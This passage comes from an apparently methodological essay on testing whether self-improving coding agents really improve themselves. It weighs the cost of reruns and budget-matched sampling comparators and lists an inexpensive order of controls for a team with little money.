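The census has other limits. It covers only papers that use the phrase, although the pattern is similar in 20 established works chosen by other researchers, where 25% have scored reruns and 20% have matched comparators. It counts only reported controls, so it misses any that a team ran but left out. A reported control can also be badly designed or have too little data. The percentages measure how often papers report the evidence, not how many self-improvement claims are false.

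### The case against demanding everything

The full experiment would be expensive. With the extra improver arm, running six kinds of search 20 times each at $1,980 per run would cost $237,600, and scoring all the agents would add about $5,600 at 5 cents per task run. At about $7,000 per run, as with SICA, the searches alone would cost $840,000. If journals required all of this, only wealthy laboratories could publish, and even they would study fewer ideas.

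Smaller versions are feasible. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) compared four versions of a self-improving coding agent, running each five times with the same budget of about 146 million tokens per run. The total is about 2.9 billion tokens, or $14,600 at $5 per million, excluding any separate held-out scoring. One version kept part of the improver frozen, and the best version beat it by 2.9% on the paper's summary measure.

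Many useful studies need even less. Chen and colleagues say that researchers who claim only a better product should supply evidence about the product and can skip the tests of the process. A company that wants a coding agent to repair more bugs has little reason to care whether the loop or a lucky sample produced the improvement. When reruns are too expensive, they suggest that researchers limit the claim to the one run they observed. Researchers could then report that one search produced an agent that scores 7 points higher on held-out tasks, without claiming that the method generally works.

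The objection is weaker when authors claim in a title or abstract that an agent improved itself. This claim is about the cause of a gain, so it needs at least a budget-matched comparator. Authors who can't afford one can describe the result as a better agent found by an automated search. Changing the description is free, and it could save other teams from spending thousands of dollars trying to build on a loop that works no better than sampling.

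### What to buy first

A team with little money should start with the controls that rule out the most for the least. In the running example, a sensible order would be:

1. **Before the first run, at almost no cost.** Set aside the held-out tasks, use one model in every role, log every model call and human repair, save each version of the improver, and write the analysis plan.
2. **About $80.** Score the seed and evolved agents once each on the 800 held-out tasks. If the evolved agent is no better, the team can stop.
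3. **Another $100 to $200.** Test a constant answer or another trivial baseline, give the seed as much compute per task as the evolved agent uses, and inspect some passing solutions by hand.
4. **About $2,000.** Run independent sampling once at the same total cost as the loop.
5. **About $8,000.** Run the loop and sampling two more times each.
6. **At least $4,000 more, and only for a claim about the improver.** Apply the first and last improvers to identical copies of the seed agent, and repeat the pair if money allows.

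If a stronger model wrote the edits, the team should repeat the loop with the solver's own model writing them before rerunning the original setup any further. Otherwise, every rerun would include the same outside help.

The first five steps, including the original run, cost a little over $12,000. Under the earlier assumptions, three runs of each method could reliably detect a difference between the loop and sampling only if it were about 6 points or more. The team could show that its evolved agent beats the seed by 7 points, but the 3-point gain from the loop would remain uncertain, and the paper should report it with its interval. If the team wants more certainty, it should decide on the number of extra runs in advance, because adding runs until the result becomes significant is another way of selecting lucky results.
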